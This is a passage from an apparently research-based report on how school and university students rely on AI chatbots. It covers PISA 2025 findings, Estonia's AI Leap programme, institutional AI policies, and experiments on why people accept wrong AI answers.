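The gap averages about 20 points for specific tasks such as summarising, research and drafting, but it varies widely by country and by how students use the chatbot.

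| Chatbot use | Science score |
|---|---|
| Daily drafting, compared with never | 28 points lower (481 and 509) |
| Weekly or daily drafting, New Zealand | 36 points lower |
| Weekly or daily drafting, Canada | 29 points lower |
| Weekly or daily drafting, Macao (China) | 21 points higher |
| Weekly or daily drafting, Thailand | 24 points higher |
| Weekly use "to help me learn", compared with never | About the same |

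The 28-point gap in the first row comes from The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). Peoples Gazette (2026) describes it as adjusted for socio-economic status. The other rows are from Schleicher and the OECD chapter. Canada and New Zealand missed at least one of PISA's sampling standards, so their figures are less certain.

Schleicher warns that the gap doesn't prove chatbots lower scores, and the detailed results support this warning. Students who use chatbots for summaries or research no more than twice a year score lower than those who never do, and lower than those who do so monthly or weekly. Two AI summaries a year can't have lowered anyone's science score much, so the rare users and the non-users must have differed in some other way.

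Family background probably doesn't explain that difference, because students who don't use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer homes, which usually goes with lower scores, and frequent users from richer ones. A more likely explanation, which Schleicher also mentions, is that struggling students turn to chatbots more. A student who finds a chapter hard to read has more reason to ask for a summary.

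Chatbots may still do some harm. Daily users score lower than non-users for all four purposes, and a student who has a chatbot draft every essay gets less practice at writing and thinking. The PISA data can't show how much of the gap comes from lost practice and how much from weaker students choosing to use chatbots.

Comparing countries doesn't settle whether AI use affects scores either. Countries where students use AI more for schoolwork tend to have lower science scores, but differences in use account for only 16 percent of the variation in scores. Singapore scores very well with heavy use, and Japan and Estonia score well with much less.

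### How many students have the lessons

About six in ten students in OECD countries said they assess AI-generated information in school lessons. The share ranged from 31 percent to more than 80 percent across countries and economies. Of the students who did this, 46 percent did it sometimes, 33 percent often and 22 percent very often. About a third of all students therefore do it often or very often, a smaller share than use a chatbot every week to help them learn.

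Lessons on judging online information in general are more common, and about eight in ten students reported them. Disadvantaged students were less likely than others to report assessing AI output in class. The OECD is concerned that this could create a new divide. That concern seems reasonable whether or not the lessons affect science scores, because these students also need to know when a chatbot is wrong.

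### Do students with the lessons score higher?

The answer depends on which students are compared.

| Comparison | Difference in science | Adjusted for socio-economic profile? |
|---|---|---|
| Among students with the lessons: those who use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, against rarer users and non-users | Slightly higher | Not stated |
| Among daily users: those regularly asked to assess AI output, against those who aren't | 13 points higher | Not stated |
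| Among all students: those who assess AI output in lessons, against those who don't | No average link | Yes, for both students and schools |

The 13-point figure is from The Star, and the other two results are from the OECD chapter. The OECD's chart of scores by chatbot use has a note about socio-economic adjustment, but its chart combining chatbot use with lessons doesn't. The OECD reports the combined pattern only as an average across its member countries and doesn't say how many countries it holds in.

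The finding of no average link is in a footnote, but it is the best evidence of the three on whether the lessons raise scores. It comes from comparing students who have the lessons with students who don't, after adjusting for at least one obvious difference between them. The first row can't show the effect of the lessons because everyone in that comparison has them.

Some lessons on assessing chatbots' answers are unlikely to have added 13 points in science, which is about two thirds of a year of learning. OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* notes that scores reflect everything students have learned up to age 15, and chatbots reached the public only in late 2022. The third row still doesn't rule out some benefit for daily users, who have the most AI output to check.

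Students who assess online information in class do score higher on average. The OECD suggests that AI output may be different because judging it also requires some understanding of how AI produces it. Another possibility is that when eight in ten students report a kind of lesson, the rest include many who weren't paying attention, and those students would probably do worse in science anyway.

### How a gap can appear without any effect

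Better-resourced schools may be more likely to offer lessons on AI, and their students tend to score higher for many other reasons. In an invented example, 100 daily chatbot users attend well-resourced schools and average 505 points, while another 100 attend other schools and average 475. In the first group 80 students take the lessons, compared with 40 in the second, and the lessons have no effect on anyone's score.

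| | Well-resourced schools | Other schools | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the lessons | 80 students at 505 | 40 students at 475 | 495 |
| Didn't have the lessons | 20 students at 505 | 60 students at 475 | 482.5 |

Students with the lessons score 12.5 points higher overall, almost exactly the gap in the press report, but within each kind of school the gap is zero. The OECD's adjustment works on a similar principle, though a socio-economic index can't capture everything that makes one school better than another. An education ministry introducing the lessons over two years could account for those other differences by choosing the first year's schools at random and testing students in all schools before the remaining ones began.

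Differences in what students remember could also produce a gap. If two students sit through the same lesson on AI errors, the one who listened is more likely to report it a year later, and she is also more likely to have listened in science. Researchers could use teachers' records of what each class did to separate having the lesson from remembering it. They could also check how often students in the same class disagree about whether they had it.

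PISA tests each student only once, so researchers can't tell from its scores alone whether chatbot use makes students struggle or is more common among students who were already struggling. They also need scores from before the students started using chatbots. A country that keeps primary school results could link them to its PISA data and compare students who were doing equally well at age 11.

The link between chatbot use and scores could also reverse because students who have the lessons use chatbots for different purposes. Where teachers set work on AI output, students who use a chatbot every week may be doing their homework, while weekly users elsewhere may include more students looking for a shortcut. Frequent users would then do relatively well in classes with the lessons, even if nobody there had become better at spotting errors. Records of what students typed into the chatbot would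 help test this.

Schleicher is careful about cause and effect when he discusses chatbot use, but less so when he discusses checking. He writes that the abilities to verify claims and compare sources "will also improve academic performance", which PISA 2025 doesn't show, though it may be true.

### Believing in checks

Across OECD countries, 83 percent of students agreed that information from a single source "should be checked from a range of other reliable sources". The figure was 96 percent in Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, the Chinese regions that took part as one group, and below 70 percent in six countries, including Bulgaria and Rwanda. Students who agreed tended to do better in science.

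Schleicher takes this as a sign that "most students do carry out checks". But the survey statement is about what people should do, and it doesn't mention AI, so a student could agree with it and still copy a chatbot's answer without checking it.

Schleicher also combines the answers with a question about whether to rely more on common sense than on scientific studies. About 46 percent of students favoured both checking and scientific studies, while another 37 percent favoured checking but put common sense first. He worries that the second group will accept AI answers that sound right. This is plausible, because a fluent error can agree with common sense, but these students did not judge any AI answers.

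Other questions were closer to behaviour. The *Cuestionario de Familiaridad con Tecnologías de la Información y la Comunicación* (Spain's Ministry of Education, 2026), the Spanish version of PISA's questionnaire on digital technology, asks students whether they compare sources when they look for information online, check its accuracy before sharing it on social media, and check it with teachers, friends or parents. These questions all concern online information in general. A student who asks a friend could truthfully report a check even if the friend got the answer from the same chatbot.

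The education professor Sánchez Vera points out in *Reacción a "Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report"* that many of PISA's questions on technology and AI record perceptions of teaching, not direct observation of it. The data on students' habits have the same limitation, as do surveys of checking elsewhere. The science scores do measure performance, but only in science.

The lessons could improve students' checking without changing their PISA scores. The statistics study by Tiffany Li and colleagues suggests that catching errors can protect learning. But if a chatbot rarely makes mistakes in school science, a student who catches them all will learn only slightly more science than one who catches none. That could change with the 2029 round, which may test whether students can tell right AI output from wrong.

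## How school and university policies shape reliance on AI

Students who have had a lesson on AI errors go back to courses with their own rules about AI. Those rules can change how much students use AI, whether they admit it, and whether they check what it tells them. These effects are easy to confuse, because the number of wrong answers a student accepts depends on how much she uses AI as well as on how well she checks:

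wrong answers accepted = AI answers received × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones she accepts

Suppose a student gets 200 answers from AI in a term, 5 percent are wrong, and she accepts 60 percent of the wrong ones. She ends up with six errors. She would end up with three if a new rule halved her use of AI, or if a lesson halved the share of wrong answers she accepts. But the rule would not make her better at spotting errors, and she would lose 95 right answers, some of which she would have to find elsewhere.

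### What each policy can change

The table sets out the effects one would expect. Researchers have tested few of them.

| Policy | How much students use AI | Whether they admit it | Whether they check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning AI | Less, where teachers can enforce the ban | Less, because they would be admitting a breach | No practice at school |
| Permitting AI | Probably more | More | No change without teaching |
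| Requiring disclosure | Slightly less, if they fear lower marks | More, if honesty costs nothing | Only if they have to say how they checked |
| Grading the checking | Depends on the task | More, because the marks require it | More, at least while marks depend on it |
| Holding some assessments without AI | None during the assessment | Not needed there | Indirectly, if they learn the subject better |
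| Supplying a particular tool | More, if they like it | More, since the use is official | Depends on how the tool works |
| Training teachers | Depends on what teachers then allow | Depends on how teachers react | Depends on what teachers then teach |

Disclosure rules work only if students aren't penalized for following them. If a student loses marks for declaring AI help and a classmate who hides it doesn't, both learn to hide it next time. A teacher also can't learn from an "I used AI" checkbox whether the student checked the AI's output. A record of checks, like the one Lehigh's students handed in, is much more useful.

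Exams without AI could indirectly improve how well students check AI answers. A student who will have to solve equations alone in June has a reason to learn how, and knowing the subject helps students notice wrong answers. The exam can't measure whether she would notice an AI error, because it includes no AI output.

### Many students have little guidance

By August 2026, 37 US states had official guidance on AI in schools. This guidance reaches students only if districts and teachers act on it, and many students don't seem to be benefiting. In an October 2025 survey of 3,000 American students in grades 7 to 12, described in Britebound's *Teens and the AI Future* (2026), only 36 percent said their school taught them enough about AI.

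Europe has a similar gap. In a survey by ThinkYoung, a think tank in Brussels, 79 percent of students had used AI for schoolwork and 47 percent had received guidance on it. If both figures are shares of the whole sample, at least 32 percent had used it without guidance. Fundación Vodafone's *AI in European schools* (2025) also reports that fewer than half of students felt their school had prepared them adequately for AI. None of these figures shows what the guidance was, which could be anything from a teacher saying "don't copy from ChatGPT" to a lesson spent tracing references.

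A university-wide policy on AI doesn't guarantee that every course will have the same rules. The University of Tartu in Estonia supports the use of AI, but *Kas tudengite tehisaruoskused jõuavad ootustele järele?* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, describes large differences between subjects. Some departments take AI for granted, others are suspicious of it, and students may hear one lecturer recommend what another discourages. These students have good reason to keep quiet about using AI, and may learn more about each lecturer's attitude than about which AI answers to check.

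Upper secondary students in Estonia have asked for clearer rules on using AI. *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026), an Õpetajate Leht article by Helis Luks, who managed the project, describes discussions with 950 students in 18 schools between March and May 2026. Students thought it unfair when their own work got a lower grade than a text written with AI. They suggested making homework voluntary and replacing some written work with oral answers. Both ideas would reduce the reward for handing in AI text, but neither involves checking it.

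The Estonian Human Development Report (2026) attributes much of students' reliance on AI to grading. It argues that if students lose marks for mistakes and gain none for understanding, they will naturally use AI to produce flawless work. Such grading would also affect what they check. A student who wants a flawless essay has a reason to look up a doubtful date, but less reason to check an explanation that she herself will never have to give.

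### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia has gone well beyond guidance with its national programme AI Leap (TI-Hüpe), which gives upper secondary students an AI app designed for learning, trains their teachers and pays for the teachers' premium AI tools. The programme's director, Visak (2025), said it aims to help young Estonians learn to manage themselves in the age of AI, with equal access to the best tools and teaching on how to use them sensibly.

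The argument for acting was that students were already using AI. In early 2024, 90 percent of upper secondary students in an Estonian survey had used it for learning. Ten months later, 47 percent of teachers had never used it in their work, according to Piret Oppi, the programme manager, in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026).

The pilot year covered about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and nearly 5,000 teachers. The education ministry and private companies split the €4 million budget equally. These figures come from a case study that Apolitical, a network for public servants, wrote with help from AI. The case study says the pilot included all 154 of the country's upper secondary schools, but Visak (2026) gives 154 out of 156.

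From August 2025, Estonian teachers had free premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and schools set up groups in which teachers compared what worked in their own subjects. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) gives 1 September 2025 as the planned start date for students, but the law did not yet allow schools to use AI apps in teaching. Parliament changed the law in December, and students got the app in late January 2026. The delay gave teachers several months to prepare, which probably helped.

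ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported before the launch that students didn't want the app, a second problem that proved harder to fix.

### An app that asks before it answers

OpenAI and researchers from the University of Tartu built the AI Leap app on ChatGPT. According to Apolitical, ordinary ChatGPT writes an essay on Greek gods when a student requests one, while the AI Leap app first asks what the essay is for and whether she is short of time. Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* gives the example of a student who asks about the chemical properties of metals. The app replies with questions such as "What do you already know about this topic?" and asks for an example of a metal reacting.

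This makes copying slower, and it could also help students notice errors. A student who first recalls that sodium reacts violently with water can compare the app's later statements with that fact. In the statistics study by Tiffany Li and colleagues, many learners checked a reply only when it conflicted with something they knew, so recalling what they know beforehand might make conflicts easier to notice. But a student who remembers nothing about metals will eventually have to rely on what the app tells her, and a wrong statement at the end of a patient conversation may be more convincing than one in a pasted essay.

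The developers test the app against 19 criteria for good tutoring, which Estonian educational psychologists drew up. The criteria include helping students plan, having them explain their reasoning and prompting them to catch their own mistakes. *A technorealistic approach to AI literacy in Estonian schools*, a favourable opinion piece by Markeviciute, describes the app as training students to question AI output, but the criteria that Apolitical lists don't include getting students to catch the app's mistakes. The developers could add a criterion that the app suggests an outside source whenever it gives an important fact.

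The app may make more errors because it replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that models do worse in languages that are rare in their training text. The Institute of the Estonian Language has started testing models on Estonian language, culture and safety, and AI Leap plans to extend the tests to school subjects. If AI Leap publishes the results by subject, teachers could tell students where the app is most likely to be wrong. Puppart and Aru's text on ChatGPT's limits, which other students at Estonian schools read in 2024, did not include this kind of information.

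### The first year's figures

By May 2026, the app had missed its targets for student use.

| | May 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Invited students who had opened an account | 63% (12,417 of 19,674) | 80% |
| Students with an account who used it that month | 46% (5,705) | 60% |
| Invited teachers who had opened a ChatGPT account | 75% (3,895 of 5,174) | 80% |
| Teachers with an account who used it that month | 54% (2,113) | 60% |

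The figures are from Visak's slides, and the percentages for opened accounts are calculated from the counts. Only 29 percent of the invited students used the app in a month. About 90 percent of upper secondary students were already using AI two years earlier, so most of their AI use presumably still happens in other tools, which don't prompt them to say what they already know.

Apolitical points out that AI Leap doesn't try to increase use for its own sake, and a student who writes an essay without any chatbot has done nothing wrong. Low use is a problem only if students are avoiding this app in favour of one that does the work for them, and there is some evidence that they are.

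Students who answered the programme's spring 2026 survey were lukewarm about the app, with an average overall satisfaction of 3.07 against a target of 4.2. Only 20 percent were keen to recommend it and nearly half were critics, for a recommendation score (keen supporters minus critics) of −27.5. Some liked that it guides them to a solution without giving the answer away, and one compared it to an assistant teacher. Others complained that it "asks too many questions" or said that ordinary ChatGPT was better. Only 182 students answered, less than 2 percent of those with accounts, so the exact figures mean little. About 900 students had tested the app the previous autumn, and Apolitical reports that they liked being asked questions. Students may be more patient with questions during a trial than when they have homework due.

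Seven maths teachers gave a similar account in interviews in March and April 2026 for *TI-Hüppe programmi rakendumine gümnaasiumi matemaatikaõpetajate praktikas* (Kivi, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu. They said students used AI a great deal but rarely this app. One teacher quoted the usual complaint: "when I want an answer, it starts asking me all sorts of things." Students used free chatbots instead, and some photographed a problem and copied out the solution without reading it properly.

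Some of the copied solutions used methods the class had never learned, including one from university calculus. Teachers could see at once that the work wasn't the student's own, but an unfamiliar method is little evidence of whether the answer is right. One teacher worried more about students who couldn't explain how they got an answer or how they might check it. Another no longer treated homework as evidence of learning and trusted only tests in class. The seven teachers aren't a representative sample of the country, and none taught in Tallinn, but their account fits the survey.

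Access also varied between schools. A participant in the student programme who did 33 interviews at five schools says in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) that this gap was the biggest surprise, and that in some schools people didn't even know how to create an account.

### What teachers changed

AI Leap surveyed teachers twice, with 1,117 replies in late 2025 and 880 in spring 2026.

| Teachers who had | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 |
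|---|---|---|
| Changed homework because of AI | 66% | 71% |
| Directed students to use AI apps | 64% | 68% |
| Changed how they give feedback | 43% | 48% |
| Changed their grading system | 29% | 31% |

Grading changed least, by two points, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. Yet Oppi considers assessment crucial. She argues that teachers who grade only the final answer won't know whether the student checked sources, noticed errors or could justify a choice. She wants them to look at students' questions, doubts and corrections as well. That would come close to grading how students check their work, but more than two thirds of the teachers hadn't changed their grading.

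The teachers reported these changes themselves, and the surveys had no comparison group. Teachers could say they had changed homework because of AI whether they now set it in class or now had students verify three AI claims. The programme's teachers had been free to experiment since August, so many may have made the easy changes before the first survey.

In September 2026, AI Leap expanded to vocational schools and to basic schools, which teach younger pupils. According to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), basic-school pupils don't get the app, and the programme is training their teachers instead. In the same article, Visak says these pupils already use AI on a massive scale. Withholding the app doesn't keep AI away from them, but it gives their teachers time to learn what to warn them about.

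### The risk assessment and the unfinished trial

AI Leap also paid for an assessment of its own risks. From January to June 2026, a group led by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics studied the programme's documents and interviewed the people who run it. TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* lists 12 risks. Five concern education, including damage to honest learning and reliable assessment, a weaker relationship between teachers and students, and too much extra work for teachers. Three concern society, including a poor fit with Estonian culture and students treating AI as human. The other four are data breaches, rising prices, service breakdowns, and the possibility that a home-grown app would be worse.

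None of the 12 risks in the assessment is about students believing wrong answers. The closest is the first, that the app may not sufficiently support the goals of Estonian education. An expert could reasonably count poor judgement of AI output under that risk, but without its own heading it is easy to leave unmeasured. The assessment describes what could go wrong but doesn't estimate how often it does. Its main conclusion, which few would dispute, is that AI can strengthen Estonian education only if educational goals guide the technology.

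A randomised trial involving more than 9,000 students, which the University of Tartu is running with Stanford University and OpenAI, should give better evidence. Researchers will use standardised tests and students' chat logs, and track changes in motivation, persistence and learning strategies. Apolitical expected findings in 2026. Visak's timetable puts interim results in the 2026/27 school year and the main results in 2027/28. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

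Researchers could learn more about reliance from chat logs than from a questionnaire. They can see whether a student challenges a wrong statement, asks for a source or pastes in a whole worksheet. They can't see whether the student opens a textbook, so one who looks everything up would look the same as one who believes everything. The logs also cover only the official app. If students take their time with questions in the app but use ordinary ChatGPT to get their homework done, the logs will make them look more careful than they are. Giving all students in the trial a short test with right and wrong AI answers would avoid both problems.

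OpenAI supplies the app, helped to design it and is a partner in the trial, so it has a commercial interest in the result. On its page about working with governments, OpenAI says that ChatGPT Edu reached more than 30,000 students, educators and researchers in Estonia in its first year, including those at universities. In the schools, about 16,300 students and teachers had opened an account by May, and about 7,800 used it that month. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* reports how many teachers in Kazakhstan and Slovakia find ChatGPT useful and how much time they save. Those results don't show whether anyone checks the output.

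### Sydney and California State

The University of Sydney divides assessments into secured and open ones. Secured assessments, such as supervised exams and practical tests, take place in person, and students may use AI only if the course allows it. In open assessments, such as most essays and projects, students may use AI but must acknowledge it.

The policy is based on the assumptions that a university can't enforce a ban on AI in unsupervised work and that over-reliance will show up in secured assessments, where a student who let a chatbot write her essays has to manage without it. The second assumption is probably true of a student who learned nothing, but less true of one who learned the subject well yet accepts whatever a chatbot tells her about the parts she doesn't know. She could do well in the exam and still hand in a project with invented references. A marker would have to look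 up the references to find out, and dividing assessments into secured and open doesn't in itself require that.

The split clearly helps with disclosure. When AI is allowed in all open work, students have little reason to hide it, provided that markers don't quietly penalise those who admit it. Sydney could check how honest students' declarations are by comparing them with an anonymous survey.

In February 2025, California State University announced that it would give ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. One argument for the deal is that students who can't afford a subscription get the same tool as those who can. The university also offers training, and teachers still decide what to allow in their own courses.

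Providing students with an official chatbot and training treats lack of access and lack of skill as bigger problems than over-reliance. Students may trust an official chatbot more, since a university wouldn't normally hand out a textbook that is sometimes wrong. But the training might make them more careful. Usage figures don't show which effect is larger, because they don't record what students do with the answers.

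Neither university seems to have published a comparison of how often students accepted wrong AI answers before and after its policy. The Sydney approach produces useful evidence about learning without AI, and with a small change, its open assessments could also provide evidence about whether students check AI answers. The Californian approach could do the same if courses had students check answers from the tool everyone has. Departments could choose to include this checking in course requirements such as Purdue's.

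### Do different rules change checking?

There seems to be no published trial that assigned students to different AI rules and then measured how well they told right AI answers from wrong ones. The closest evidence is about different tools.

The best evidence comes from a trial in Turkey by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, with nearly a thousand high-school maths students. Some practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some used a tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints without giving the answer, and a comparison group had no AI. During practice, scores were 48 percent higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127 percent higher with the tutoring version than in the comparison group. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the comparison group, while those who had used the tutoring version scored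 about the same.

Unrestricted access harmed learning, and the redesigned tool largely prevented the harm. Students who used the redesigned tool scored much higher in practice than those without AI, but no better on the exam. The trial supports AI Leap's choice of an app that guides students, but the Turkish students used the chatbots in supervised practice sessions, whereas Estonian students can switch to another chatbot. The researchers had also given the tutoring version the correct solutions and common mistakes, so it made fewer errors. The exam tested maths, and a student could do well without ever checking a chatbot's answer.

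OpenAI has also tested a tool of this kind. TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time* describes a randomised trial with more than 300 college students. Some studied with versions of ChatGPT's study mode and others with ordinary online resources. This trial also measured exam performance. Students with study mode scored about 15 percent higher in microeconomics, but the results differed between subjects. OpenAI worked with the University of Tartu and Stanford, its partners in the Estonian trial, to develop its framework for longer studies.

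Ma and colleagues' study of Chinese vocational students came closer to measuring whether students check. All the students received the same instruction to verify, but those with only a chatbot cross-checked least, so a rule to check everything may have different effects depending on which tools students have.

A university could test its rules directly in one large first-year course:

1. It randomly assigns seminar groups to a ban on AI, permission to use it with a short declaration, or permission with marks for checking.
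2. An anonymous survey during the term asks students how much AI they used. Comparing the totals with the signed declarations shows how many students in each group admitted it.
3. Some weeks after the marked work ends, all students do the same task with a mix of right and wrong AI answers and no marks for checking.

The university might find that the ban does better on the first measure but worse on the third, or that marks for checking have no effect once it stops awarding them.

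### The case for restriction and the case for guided use

The case for restriction is strongest for beginners. The Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse when they had to work without it, and a rule against using it during practice would have protected them. Beginners in the statistics study reported few of the chatbot's errors, which is another reason to keep chatbots out of a course until students know the basics. PISA's link between daily chatbot use and lower science scores is much weaker support, since the chatbot use may not have caused the lower scores.

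Restriction works best where teachers can see what students do. At home, a ban may mostly change whether students admit to using AI. Kivi's teachers describe students who copy from whatever chatbot is quickest, and a rule won't stop them if nobody can tell. A student who uses AI secretly also can't ask a teacher whether an answer looks right, and after she leaves school she will have to judge AI output without any practice.

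The case for guided use rests partly on those limits and partly on better results from teaching and design. The tutoring chatbot in Turkey avoided most of the harm of the ordinary one. The French workshop led pupils to ask more follow-up questions, and Lehigh's marking gave students a reason to check. These results don't show that guided students later catch more false answers by themselves, but the students have practised some of the skills involved. A school that tells students to always verify answers, as Charleston's course does, still has to give them time to do it and some way of knowing which answers matter.

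Current evidence favours keeping AI out of early practice and supervised tests, then allowing it in work that requires students to show how they checked the AI's output. Supplying a special app is harder to justify, since it can guide only the students who use it.

AI Leap plans to make its app more flexible in 2026/27, presumably because some students found it tiresome. That should bring more of them back, but if the new version gives answers sooner, it will become more like the chatbots it was meant to replace.

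## Why knowing that AI errs often does not lead to checking

Many students who know that chatbots make mistakes still accept wrong answers. There are at least four possible explanations, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Explanation | Why a student doesn't check | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Checking takes time and accepting takes almost none | Rewards for being right, practice with feedback |
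| Overconfidence | She is sure her answers are right | Having to explain an answer in her own words |
| Crude distrust | She suspects every answer equally, so none stands out | Warnings tied to particular answers or kinds of error |
| Missing knowledge | She can't see that anything is wrong | Subject teaching, answering before the AI does |

More than one of these reasons can apply to the same student. The evidence is strongest for effort, because in one experiment people rejected far more wrong advice, but no more right advice, when they had money at stake and feedback on their answers. Nearly all the experiments tested adults answering short questions for small payments, so the results are at best a rough guide to what a class of 14-year-olds would do.

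### Effort

A student may spend ten minutes checking an AI's answer only to confirm that it was right, when she could have accepted it and finished her homework. If effort is what keeps people from checking, we would expect them to judge answers more carefully when they are rewarded for accuracy and less carefully when they are short of time.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested both predictions at the Wharton School. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

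Two thirds of the participants could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its correct advice and 79.8 percent of its wrong advice.

The second figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. Participants without AI got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with AI got 71.0 percent right when its advice was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Access to a wrong AI therefore lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points, which is serious but much less than a reader might infer from "four out of five". Nobody had told participants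 that the AI would be wrong about half the time, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a reliable system can be sensible.

Lack of time doesn't explain the result. In a second experiment with 485 people, those with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72.3 percent of the wrong advice, and those with no time limit followed 74.6 percent. Extra time doesn't help people who don't use it to check. In the Estonian experiment, students who took longer over a decision rejected more wrong advice, but also more right advice.

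Rewards and feedback made much more difference. In the third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave one group 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether their answer was right.

| When participants consulted the AI | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |

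These people also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. They still followed more than half of the wrong advice. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which also showed people how often the AI was wrong. Students rarely get that information from an ordinary chatbot.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested payment without feedback. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. The results therefore show how people treat wrong answers, not how well they do with an ordinary chatbot. When the researchers tried three leading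 chatbots in July 2026, the chatbots often got these questions right.

In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. Payment raised the accuracy of people with AI from 9 to 16 percent on average, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. People with neither AI nor payment got about 27 percent right. The table shows one of the three experiments, with 843 participants. The share of wrong answers is 100 percent minus the other two figures.

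| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI, no payment | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| AI, payment | 16% | 76% | 8% |

At these rates, paid participants with AI lost an average of 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent for those without it. They could have avoided any loss by answering "I don't know" every time.

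Payment worked partly by making people consult the AI less, from 5.3 to 4.5 times over six questions. In another experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, payment still raised accuracy from 7 to 14 percent, so it also led people to overrule the AI more. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked up an answer elsewhere, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that people verified more.

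The gain was also smaller than at Wharton, where accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice rose from 30.7 to 45.5 percent. Feedback may explain some of the difference, and the type of question may too. A person can check the price of a ball in her head, but to check the colour of a uniform she has to remember the film or find a picture. A possible gain of 60 cents gives her little reason to search for a picture.

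If effort is the obstacle, teachers should reward checking, as the Lehigh course did by giving marks for it, and have students practise with immediate feedback. A class could judge ten AI answers, some right and some wrong, and find out after each one whether they were correct. This fits the results for Li's American students, who improved more on the task for which the class had gone over the right answers. But Shaw and Nave measured behaviour only while the money and feedback lasted. Pupils might go back to accepting every answer once a teacher stopped marking their checks.

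### Overconfidence

People who are sure of an answer have little reason to check it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) measured how accurately people judge their results with ChatGPT. They asked 246 US adults to solve 20 logic problems from the entrance test for American law schools. Participants had to consult ChatGPT on every problem and, at the end, estimate how many they had got right. A second experiment included a group without AI and promised everyone extra money for an accurate estimate.

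| | Right answers out of 20 | Participants' estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second experiment of Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by nearly four points, but so did people without it. ChatGPT raised scores and estimates by about the same amount, which makes the paper's title misleading about this experiment. The promise of money didn't reduce the overestimate, so people don't seem to misjudge their scores just because they aren't trying to be accurate.

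AI can inflate confidence much more on questions that people know little about. In one of the film experiments, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when unpaid participants had access to AI, while their accuracy fell from 28 to 10 percent. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence rose from 65 to 77, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

The Aalto study's best-known finding, that the most AI-literate participants overestimated their scores the most, rests on a weak correlation. Participants rated their own technical understanding of AI, their ability to evaluate it critically and their practical skill with it. Only technical understanding was significantly related to overestimation in both experiments (r = 0.21 and 0.20), and it accounted for about 4 percent of the variation. For critical evaluation, which is closest to what lessons on AI errors teach,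 the correlations were 0.10 and 0.14, and only the second was significant.

Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that higher AI literacy "brings more overconfidence", but a correlation can't show that one causes the other. People who overrate their logic may also overrate their knowledge of AI. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* similarly warns that such questionnaires may measure how competent pupils feel, not how they manage their use of a chatbot. The Aalto results are a good reason not to assume that technical knowledge protects against overconfidence, but they don't show that AI lessons cause it.

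The study also doesn't establish whether overconfidence stops people from checking. In the first experiment, 145 of the 246 participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, typically by pasting in the problem and taking the answer. They may have skipped checking because they were confident, or stayed confident because they didn't check and so found no mistakes. Checking by their own reasoning might not have helped much, since ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7 correct answers, slightly more than participants averaged with its help.

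Daniela da Silva Fernandes, the lead researcher, suggests that AI tools ask users to explain their reasoning. Boyes (2025), who reproduces recommendations from the published paper, describes this as a short "explain-back" task before users submit their work. The Aalto experiments didn't test it. It could work well in a classroom, because a student who can't explain why the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 5 cents learns that she doesn't understand the answer. It is less likely to catch a wrong answer that comes with a convincing explanation, because she may repeat that explanation. At home, she could also have another chatbot answer the tool's question for her.

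### Crude distrust

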